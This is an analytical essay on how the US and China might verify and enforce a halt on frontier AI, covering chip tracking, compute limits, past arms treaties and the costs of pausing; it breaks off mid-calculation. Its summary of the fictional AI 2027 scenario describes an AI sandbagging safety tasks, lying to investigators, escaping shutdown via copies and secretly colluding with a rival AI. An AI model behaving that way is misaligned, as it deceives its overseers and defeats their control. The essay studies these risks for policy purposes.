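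None of the draft's fifteen articles is mainly about protecting model weights. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists weight security among the measures most plans for a halt need. It rates this measure's technological readiness as "medium", meaning it would take significant effort to put into practice.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. A suspected state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Once the Council approved an inspection, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The process could take little more than a week, fast enough for a breakout time of ten weeks. Penalties would start with sanctions. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres, and every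 member would promise in advance not to treat such action as aggression.

These procedures are weakest against the two states that matter most. The Council acts only by consensus, so China and the United States could each block an inspection on their own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own spies and threats, much as under sabotage deterrence. It is also hard to believe that a nuclear power would keep a promise not to retaliate just after a rival had destroyed its data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention is formally stricter, because its members cannot refuse a short-notice inspection, but no member has ever demanded one.

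### Which checks exist today

Governments already have several ways to find chips and secret projects. They have fewer ways to see what a chip is doing.

| Method | What it can show | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and site inspections | Where declared chips are | In use for export controls |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, espionage | Secret projects | In use for other weapons |
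| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where a connected chip is | Prototype |
| Measuring power or current | Whether chips are training a model | Early experiments |
| Fingerprinting network traffic | Whether a site hides its results | Design only |
| Tamper-resistant controls inside chips | What a chip is allowed to run | Mostly proposals |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, with labour as the main constraint. But inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers, while one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) advise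 inspectors to check that the equipment runs. They also propose choosing chips at random and giving the owner a day or two to ship them to a nearby American embassy or consulate.

Satellite detection works well only for large data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a test in which an automated system recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. Large sites need distinctive cooling equipment, but a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

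Paper trails help fill this gap. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. They think a state would struggle to hide 100,000 H100s in one place, but they can't rule it out.

Methods for locating chips have improved. A server at a known location sends a chip a coded message, and the delay before the reply sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated built-in location tracking "low", their grade for technology without a working prototype. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have since built a rudimentary version for the H100 and that Nvidia is working on its own. They estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a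 year. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously backed a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. A smuggler could distort the timing by rerouting traffic or leave the chip disconnected, though a disconnected chip would still show up as missing if a register listed it.

Finding out what a chip is doing is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent checks. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work need little preparation. Security features inside chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and power sensors could reveal more, but cheats can probably get round them until engineers make much more progress.

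Researchers are working on these problems. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current an Nvidia H200 draws, including when training was hidden among ordinary use of a finished model. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose taking a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre, so that an auditor could later demand the original data and check that it matched. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

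Scher and colleagues think that controls inside chips would need another two to five years of development before they could resist a competent state. Until then, their draft relies on inspectors with continuous access to the chips. If inspectors still can't tell what a chip is doing, its owner has to switch it off. This last resort is reliable but gives up the economic benefits of the AI running on the chip.

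Research leaves even less trace than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half the new methods behind two leading models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. The draft leaves clusters of twice that size unmonitored. But many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so a secret project would eventually need more chips. Scher lists 28 possible checks and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective against secret projects. He informally guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project would need few people, leaving few potential whistleblowers.

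### How a fixed limit loses its force

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.1 a year between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months over the same period, or a factor of about 2.7 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a yearly factor of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about ten, but its individual results range from 2 to 400, and it describes its method as quite unreliable.

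Scher and colleagues assume a factor of three. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train when the halt begins. This figure is invented, since nobody knows the real one. The times below use Scher and colleagues' assumptions about how fast the chips work.

| Years into the halt | FLOP needed | Time on 10,000 hidden H100s | Time on 16 unmonitored H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 3.2 years | 2,000 years |
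| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 130 days | 220 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 14 days | 25 years |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 38 hours | 2.7 years |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 4 hours | 16 weeks |

If training a dangerous system initially takes N FLOP, the ban's threshold is T FLOP, and the compute needed falls by a factor of k each year, the ban stops covering the system after log(N/T)/log(k) years. That is about 6.3 years with the values used here, three years if k is 10, and a little over nine if k is 2.1. Hidden sites become a serious problem much sooner. After two years, 10,000 H100s could train the system in about four months, and satellites may miss a site with only slightly fewer chips.

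The draft lets regulators lower the limits quickly as methods improve. But to keep the same margin, they would have to divide the 16-chip limit by three every year, which would bring it below one chip after three years. They would then have to monitor individual chips and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The research limits are therefore essential to a long halt. If they slowed the yearly improvement in methods from a factor of 3 to 1.3, the ban in this example would last about 26 years.

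A cap on training might slow this erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more as training runs grow. The other changes made training only about 2.6 times more efficient over eleven years, or roughly 9% a year. If all runs stayed small, new methods might therefore bring much smaller gains. But the paper covers only pretraining, and developers also improve models through later training and by letting them work longer on each problem.

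In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks governments could recover if someone found a way to cheat the monitors, but that undoing the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a user can run it on a few. If an open model could automate AI research, a halt would have to control even small clusters.

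The draft's approach to existing models already looks out of date. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought these models could not do much to advance superintelligence, so they concentrated on training and let people keep using the models. By November 2026 METR believed that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably. A halt that began now would probably have to restrict some uses of existing models too. That would mean examining what users ask the models to do, which is more intrusive than counting training calculations.

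New chip factories are less likely to surprise anyone. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is not currently feasible. A greater danger is that a country could join the agreement, legally build up its chip industry, and then leave. The draft therefore requires the United States and China to approve every transfer of chipmaking equipment, and lets the Council cap yearly chip production. A state that leaves must give 12 months' notice and surrender its larger clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be difficult to enforce, since sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

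Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler alternative in which every country stops making AI chips. Rivals could easily see whether the factories had shut down. Existing chips would remain, so this would work best if dangerous AI needed far more compute than the world already has.

The greatest uncertainty is about chips that states have already hidden. Smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, according to Scher and colleagues, and no complete record shows where they went. Barnett warns that governments expecting a halt might stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to open military data centres. Even a state with no hidden chips would then struggle to prove it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers data centres hidden underwater, and notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether other states could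 detect them.

### How each pathway helps or hinders

The ratings below are inferences from how each pathway works. They describe what a government would start with if it decided to halt.

| Requirement | Light-touch development | National project | Sabotage deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the ban | Mixed: many public models to compare, many companies to object | Mixed: few developers to cover, officials who want exemptions | Weak: red lines stay vague |
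| Location of chips | Good, but worsening: sales records exist, owners multiply | Mixed: the state knows its own chips, rivals do not | Mixed: spies find the large sites |
| Monitoring of use | Mixed: sites can admit monitors, but there are many | Mixed: one operator to control, military work to protect | Weak: outsiders see buildings better than workloads |
| Secure weights | Weak: open releases and modest security | Good: military protection | Mixed: closed to terrorists, open to rival spies |
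| Research limits | Weak: staff and methods move freely | Mixed: strict at home, invisible from abroad | Weak: small projects escape notice |
| Inspection | Good: mostly trade secrets to protect | Weak: hardened, classified sites | Weak: surveillance without consent |
| Response to violations | Weak: nobody has agreed one | Mixed: strong against others, weak against itself | Mixed: credible threats, no agreed limits |
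| American and Chinese participation | Mixed: less fear, less control over companies | Weak: firm control, little trust | Mixed: a shared fear of war, deep suspicion |

Light-touch development does best on inspection. A company that rents out computing power has trade secrets to protect, but it has customers, shareholders and building permits, and it seldom has military plans on its chips. Its sales records also help show where chips are. But more companies buy chips every year, which makes the records harder to follow and gives monitors more sites to cover. Open releases and frequent job changes spread weights and methods. The many public models would at least help officials decide where to set the limit, although companies would probably lobby for a high one, as they did over the American testing order. Private development alarms China less than a state project would, but Congress would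 probably have to pass a law before Washington could keep a promise to halt.

A national project reverses most of these strengths and weaknesses. One organisation is easier to define, monitor and switch off than a whole industry. Military security would protect its weights, and secrecy rules would keep its researchers from taking methods elsewhere. These advantages help the government that owns the project, but a rival sees hardened buildings, classified research and chips that might be doing weapons work, and can't easily tell whether the project has stopped or is continuing in secret. Officials would also press to exempt work they considered vital to defence. The state could punish smaller countries that broke a halt but couldn't easily be punished itself. It could bind its developers to a halt more firmly than a light-touch government could, provided the other side believed the commitment.

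Sabotage deterrence lets states monitor each other without consent. Intelligence agencies would already have mapped their rivals' largest data centres, and a state that has prepared to attack them can make a credible threat. But spies see little of what the chips are doing and may miss small research groups. Red lines stay vague, and the weak security that lets rival spies in also exposes the model weights to theft. Fear of war could bring both governments to negotiate, but each would have spent years breaking into the other's computers and might suspect that inspectors were choosing targets.

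### What three treaties suggest

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention clearly banned the weapons, and both superpowers joined it, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and Russia's president acknowledged it in 1992. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Executive Council in the MIRI draft would have the same problem.

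The case also supports the emphasis on whistleblowers, though one came forward only after about fifteen years. A secret AI project would probably employ far fewer people than the Soviet programme and could finish much sooner.

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships. They had no inspectors, but they mostly kept to the battleship limits for over a decade. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch. The navies competed instead in cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. A 1930 treaty limited cruisers too, but in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. Like a battleship, a large data centre is slow to build and visible to foreigners. If an AI treaty limited only compute, countries could compete on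 better algorithms instead, as the navies did with cruisers.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has worked best of the three. Its members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls, and they have tightened its rules repeatedly as the science improved. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries comply. Scientists found from air samples that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen after 2012. They published the finding in 2018 and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Scientists could detect these emissions without China's permission, but a hidden training run releases nothing comparable for them to detect.

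All three treaties had a definition and the participation of the main powers, so these two requirements are necessary but do not explain the different results. Visibility explains more, because members could see battleships and detect CFCs but couldn't see inside Soviet laboratories. The Montreal Protocol also offered substitutes and money, which gave governments less reason to cheat. Existing AI models could serve as a substitute under a halt, although they would do little to satisfy a government that wants military dominance. None of the treaties tests the need to secure model weights, because none of them had to stop people from copying digital files.

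As long as dangerous AI needs large data centres, light-touch development is a better starting point for an agreed halt than a national project, if visibility matters most. But chips, methods and open models also spread fastest on this pathway, so its advantage shrinks each year governments wait. Once a few hundred chips are enough to build dangerous AI, inspectors will have little to look for, and a national project's better protection of weights and methods will matter more. By then other countries may already have what they need, and a halt may no longer be achievable on any pathway.

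## Turning a national project into a halt

A national project would already have some of what a halt needs, since a single order from its government could stop most of the country's frontier AI work. Barnett and Scher would like the project's leaders to give that order, and they list questions to settle beforehand. Turning the project into a halt would take five steps: notice the danger, decide to stop, stop work at home, get rivals to stop, and move people and chips to verification.

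No AI project has tried to turn itself into a halt, and the most detailed account of an attempt is fiction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain works more and more closely with the US government and races a Chinese project called DeepCent. The outcome of a single vote determines which of two endings follows. *AI 2027* compares its task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, so it is better evidence about how officials might behave than about what advanced AI would do.

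### Noticing the danger

A project can test what a model can do, monitor its ordinary work, and set traps that give it a chance to misbehave. Researchers can also deliberately train a model to have bad goals and see whether their methods catch it. Barnett and Scher also suggest learning from easier problems. For example, if developers can't stop users from talking a model out of its safety rules, they will probably also fail to give it more complicated values.

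In *AI 2027*, the warning comes in September 2027 from the behavior of Agent-4, a system better at AI research than any human. Monitors find that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety tasks, as if it had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when its work is unrelated to either. But the probes are known to give false alarms, and each finding could have an innocent explanation.

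Such evidence leaves room for argument, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a model is secretly working against them. A detector flags 90% of hostile models but also 30% of harmless ones. If it flags this model, the chance rises to about 56%. A flag from a second, independent detector with the same error rates would raise it to about 79%. But if both detectors make the same mistakes, the second flag leaves the chance at 56%, and someone who wants to continue the project can still call the evidence inconclusive.

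Developers can also make a warning disappear without removing its cause. If they retrain the model until the detector stops flagging it, they may have fixed the model's goals or only taught it to hide them. A project could therefore agree in advance to treat a warning as unresolved until someone has explained it. Finding an explanation takes time, and Barnett and Scher argue that a racing project will solve only the easiest problems, because noticing and solving the others requires moving slowly.

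### Deciding to stop

The people who decide whether to halt would have a lot to lose. A director might lose a powerful job, and a president might have to abandon a promise to win. They might also fear that the rival would carry on alone.

OpenBrain's managers hear the warning first and keep going, because DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and officials. Worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a system nobody can trust. Their opponents say that the evidence is circumstantial and that stopping would give up the lead. The chief executive proposes more safety training and better monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed.

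In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, a difference of two people's votes.

| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Quick fixes remove the warning signs | Investigators catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down |
| November 2027 | The US refuses China's offer of a pause | The US closes five other American AI projects and sells OpenBrain most of their chips |
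| December 2027 | Officials come to rely on Agent-5, which is secretly loyal to Agent-4 | The American lead is gone, and diplomacy with China produces nothing |
| 2028 | Both countries let AI direct a huge arms build-up | Superintelligence arrives in April, and the two countries agree a treaty in July |
| 2029–2030 | A sham treaty, then human extinction | A world government under American control |

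Both endings of AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario, include a chance for a negotiated pause. In the race ending, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in November 2027 because he fears American domination and his experts have convinced him that AI may be uncontrollable. OpenBrain's managers ask the president why he would stop while winning, and he agrees. A rival will probably offer the most when it is behind and frightened, which is also when the country in the lead least wants to stop.

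If a rule set before the crisis had required seven of ten votes to continue after an unexplained warning, the project would have halted Agent-4 in both endings. A project could also let any of several people order a short stop, but require the whole committee to approve a restart. Barnett and Scher recommend that it rehearse emergencies with drills, war games and staged whistleblowing. However, a false alarm that stopped work for a month would use up half of a two-month lead, and leaders who wrote the rule could cancel it under pressure. Congress could make the rule harder to cancel by putting it into law.

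### Stopping at home

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee first locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate. Investigators then question isolated copies, and the contradictions between their answers give the committee enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain returns to older models and builds Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 makes AI research about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. The committee therefore chooses a slower race, and nothing in the scenario amounts to a halt.

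Even this shrinks OpenBrain's lead. In November the president tries to protect it by using the Defense Production Act against the other American companies, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, but by December the lead is gone. A government that wanted a halt would also have to close those companies' projects, but it could seal their chips under inspection instead of giving them to the one remaining project. If it gave them away, stopping dangerous work at home would leave a few people in charge of a stronger project, and some of OpenBrain's new leaders fantasise about taking over the world.

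The shutdown might also come too late. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel from a research training programme, describes a scenario in which Agent-4 expects to be switched off and arranges for copies of itself to escape. A stop order would then need an emergency plan for finding and containing the copies. *AI 2027* gives its officials an emergency shutdown system for suspicious data centres, but nobody knows how to prevent an escape.

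### Getting a rival to stop

Test results that could persuade foreign scientists might also show them how to build the model, and handing over the weights would give them the model itself. A summary without the secrets is safer to share but easier to dismiss. In the sequel, the United States publishes a redacted report on Agent-4, and Chinese experts suspect that it rejected the system for not serving American ambitions.

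*AI 2027* describes a similar failure. In June 2028 American diplomats say that China's best model is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. The Chinese government suspects a trick but agrees to run American-designed tests on its own computers. By then the model may control security there, so a reassuring result proves little. Two governments could avoid some of this by agreeing on tests early, while people still control the computers, and letting each side run the tests on its own models. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues more broadly for openness about AI research, so that people can learn which developments are frightening and stop pursuing them. The leaders of a project built on military secrecy would find such openness very hard to accept.

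Persuading a rival of the danger may not be enough either. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent already suspects in January 2028 that its own model is as dangerous as Agent-4, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese government chooses a quick safety method that doesn't work. A rival that fears its own model therefore also needs assurance that the leader has stopped. American cyberattacks don't stop China in the story either. They slow its progress by 40%, but it still builds a superhuman system.

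In December 2027, diplomats consider doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI development, merging the two projects, or creating an international regulator. Engineers on both sides think verification could work, but neither government trusts it enough or wants to be seen giving in, so they do nothing.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the AI systems negotiate the agreement of July 2028. The Chinese system secretly admits to the American one that it does not care about China, and agrees to cooperate in return for a minority of the resources in space. The two systems write a public peace treaty that hides this bargain. Both countries will replace their chips, at the same pace, with new ones built to run only a jointly designed AI that obeys the treaty over any later orders. If one country broke the treaty when 30% of its chips were new, it would have to fight that part of its own infrastructure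 as well as the other country.

Gradual replacement is a clever idea, and a real halt could borrow it by using chips that run only approved existing models. As a way to reach a halt, the deal has serious faults:

- It comes three months after superintelligence, so it does not prevent the danger that a halt is meant to prevent.
- American leaders hear the whole truth, while the Chinese government approves a treaty its own AI has lied about. Around 2030 AI systems help to overthrow that government.
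- The race ending has nearly the same treaty, jointly designed AI and new chips included, but there both negotiating systems are misaligned. The public would see much the same ceremony in both cases.
- It depends on OpenBrain building a trustworthy AI within about three months of the vote.

The AI Futures Project shares some of these doubts. It says the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and is not a recommendation, though it endorses the choice to slow down.

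### Moving people and chips to verification

Barnett and Scher suggest that a national project could become a "verification megaproject". Its chip designers, security engineers and model testers have many of the skills needed for verification, and its leaders might accept the change if it came with a large budget and important jobs.

The hardware need not be very expensive. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo puts the initial cost in single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre. Time is the bigger problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. A project with a two-month lead can't wait that long, so it would need a cruder check at first, such as having inspectors confirm that most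 chips are switched off.

Redirecting the staff has risks too. The people who know how to build the dangerous system might join another country's project if they lost their jobs. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A similar centre could keep AI researchers under observation. But if former project staff became inspectors, a rival might distrust them because they had recently been trying to defeat it, so the verification body would need staff from both countries from the start.

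Idle chips also tempt a country to resume training. Kokotajlo warns that if computing power keeps growing during an agreement and the agreement then fails, the race will restart with 10 or even 100 times as much. He would have both countries destroy the data centres built since the deal. A national project that stopped training but kept building data centres would give its rival good reason to doubt that it had changed course.

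### From a forecast to a plan

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since changed both their dates and their advice. When they published, 2027 was their most likely year for superhuman AI, but not their median. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The sequel also no longer assumes one dominant American company. It gives OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind, which would make a domestic stop harder to organise.

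Kokotajlo openly scorns the idea that anyone could solve alignment in three months, roughly the time OpenBrain takes in the slowdown ending. He thinks it would probably take more than a year, and he isn't sure a decade would be enough.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which recommends a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree to slow down, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its writers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the change should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The two countries would declare their computing power, publish their AI research, and let other companies and countries catch up. In the mid-2030s they would pause AI development at roughly the level of the best human experts while they worked on alignment.

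This moves the agreement from after superintelligence to well before it. Kokotajlo also now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that slowing American AI slows Chinese AI too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. If having less to copy halved a rival's speed, a six-month lead would last twelve months.

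He still thinks something like Plan A has only a 5–20% chance of happening and, if it does, about a 15% chance of ending in total catastrophe. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most likely to attract China, access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. If the United States kept a decisive lead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. A national project would worsen this conflict because its purpose is to win the lead that the deal gives away.

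Under Plan A, AI continues to improve for most of the decade, so the plan is not a halt. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that the risk of a secret project grows with time. Both objections are reasonable, but the first also applies to Plan A. In the discussion of *AI 2040* on the LessWrong forum, one of its writers called a full pause a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

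### A negotiated halt and an imposed one

A national project could reach a halt by making an agreement or by winning first and forcing everyone else to stop.

| | Negotiated halt | Halt imposed by a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | The main powers consent and share control | One government sets the terms |
| Risk of war | Highest if talks fail or someone cheats | High just before victory, and again if states resist enforcement |
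| Danger accepted first | Whatever the parties build before they agree | The full risk of building AI that can overpower nuclear states |

If the winning project wants to impose a halt because advanced AI is uncontrollable, it has to trust an AI strong enough to overrule other great powers in a very dangerous operation. A project that has just found signs of deception in its best model can't safely use that model to stop everyone else. Aiming for one narrow military capability would reduce this problem, if that capability were enough to enforce the halt.

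An imposed halt also gives rivals a reason to strike early. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a few small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the conflict limited. Talks carry some of the same danger if the leading country keeps developing AI during them, so pausing its own project would make them safer.

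Negotiated halts aren't fully voluntary either. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, and smaller states would have little choice about joining. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related argument, that real agreements limit what the parties can bargain over, whereas Plan A would let the two powers use brute force in a better-informed way. Giving other countries seats and votes would make a halt more legitimate, though it could slow decisions about suspected cheating. Even so, each rival can still restrain the other under a negotiated halt, whereas an imposed halt depends on the winner restraining itself.

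### The atomic bomb as a test

The United States began the Manhattan Project largely because it feared a German atomic bomb. In November 1944, an American intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists were far from building one. The project continued, and its total cost reached about $2 billion. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima in August. By then the project's purpose had become to defeat Japan, and some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union.

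Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Manhattan Project in December 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb program. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left on grounds of conscience. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, which kept his example from influencing anyone else. The project's original reason had disappeared. This was clearer evidence for stopping than an AI project is likely to get, but nobody had decided in advance what to do if it happened.

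The United States then tried to negotiate. In March 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant, so that a country seizing one would give the others clear warning. Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. It added punishments that no great power could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

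Baruch's plan failed largely over who should give up an advantage first, and a leading AI project would face the same dispute. Better terms probably wouldn't have saved the plan, because Stalin already had a bomb programme and good spies. The period also gives reason to doubt that one country would impose a halt on others. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control, but the American government never made that threat. It had only about nine bombs in 1946, and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe. A supporter of an AI project could fairly answer that superintelligence might be far more useful than nine bombs, but the winner would still have to be willing to use it.

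Advanced AI differs from nuclear weapons in how much it could endanger its owner. Kokotajlo notes that nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on the country that has them, and that a president can't easily use them to become a dictator at home. He thinks advanced AI could turn on its country and could help a president become a dictator. American leaders therefore have selfish reasons to stop, which their predecessors lacked in 1945. But they would also have a real competitor close behind, whereas Germany's bomb programme had already failed.

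Kokotajlo prefers a different precedent from the same years, the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two distrusted each other, and the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project, but their staffs coordinated constantly. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working together this way instead of signing a treaty and going home. But the wartime allies were already fighting a common enemy, and their cooperation broke down soon after they defeated it.

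Baruch also had to negotiate when only one country had the weapon, so any agreement seemed to favour one side. The United States and China could still negotiate before either has superintelligence. A national project would leave less time for that. If it succeeded, its government would be in Baruch's position, and its rival might have weeks to respond instead of years.

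## Weighing whether a halt is worth having

A halt would be feasible if the United States and China negotiated it in time and each could check that the other was keeping to it, but it could still leave people worse off. Whether it does depends on what they gain from the extra years, what they lose by waiting, and what happens if the halt breaks down.

### What the extra years could buy

The main gain from a halt is time for safety research, and that time is worth more at some stages than at others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom models this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He expects only moderate progress on safety until somebody has built artificial general intelligence, because researchers can't yet study the system that matters. Once they have it, but before anyone releases it widely, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress and then about a year of fast progress.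 He expects the work to slow down after that as the easier problems run out.

If he is right, an early halt gives researchers many years but little to work on. A late halt gives them the right system to study, but someone could steal it or its owners might release it.

A halt could also make war less likely, because a country that is behind would no longer be running out of time to stop its rival. This works only if each side believes the other has stopped. Bostrom warns that accusations of cheating could themselves start a conflict.

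A halt would also give society longer to adapt. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to making protection of the status quo the goal. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

### What people would lose by waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

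A ten-year halt might delay cures by less than ten years. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the objection that clinical trials, which take years, hold up new medicines more than drug discovery does. They think people should therefore ask how to make testing faster. If trials are the main obstacle, governments could save many lives during a halt by speeding them up and letting existing AI continue to help design drugs.

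Existing AI could also keep the economy growing. Semafor's *View* argues that today's models could support years of innovation even if frontier development stopped, provided companies built more data centres. A halt that capped the number of chips would hinder this. Bostrom fears that a pause could bring a recession, and that people with less hope for the future would fight harder over what there is.

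Some people would lose more from a halt than others. People who are old or seriously ill might not live to see it end, and those who are poor have less to lose from a gamble on a much better world. Bostrom argues that policymakers who give extra weight to the worst off should therefore accept superintelligence sooner.

### Lock-in, stockpiles and cheating

A halt could cause lock-in if the authority enforcing it became oppressive, or if nobody could end it. A longer halt would need more surveillance, because inspectors would have to watch ever smaller computers as AI methods improved. States could reduce the danger by limiting inspectors to chips and AI research, letting courts hear complaints, and requiring several governments to approve any use of force.

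Bostrom also worries that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. He notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, though they seem to want superintelligence eventually. An expiry date would force governments to decide whether to continue, but every AI company would also know when to be ready to race. Reviewing the halt regularly and relaxing the limits in stages would be safer.

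Another danger is a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the halt ends. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year during a five-year halt, while restricted research still makes training 1.3 times as efficient each year. Developers would then restart with about 119 times as much effective computing power as when they stopped. If governments also froze the number of chips, the increase would be less than fourfold. The freeze would prevent some of the growth that Semafor hopes for.

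If only careful developers obeyed a halt, those who broke it would gain the most. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could push AI work into the armed forces, where the public would see less of it and a small group might find it easier to plan a coup.

### Bostrom's case for accepting risk

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only people alive today, and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing, and everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Building it immediately then lengthens the average life if

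(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

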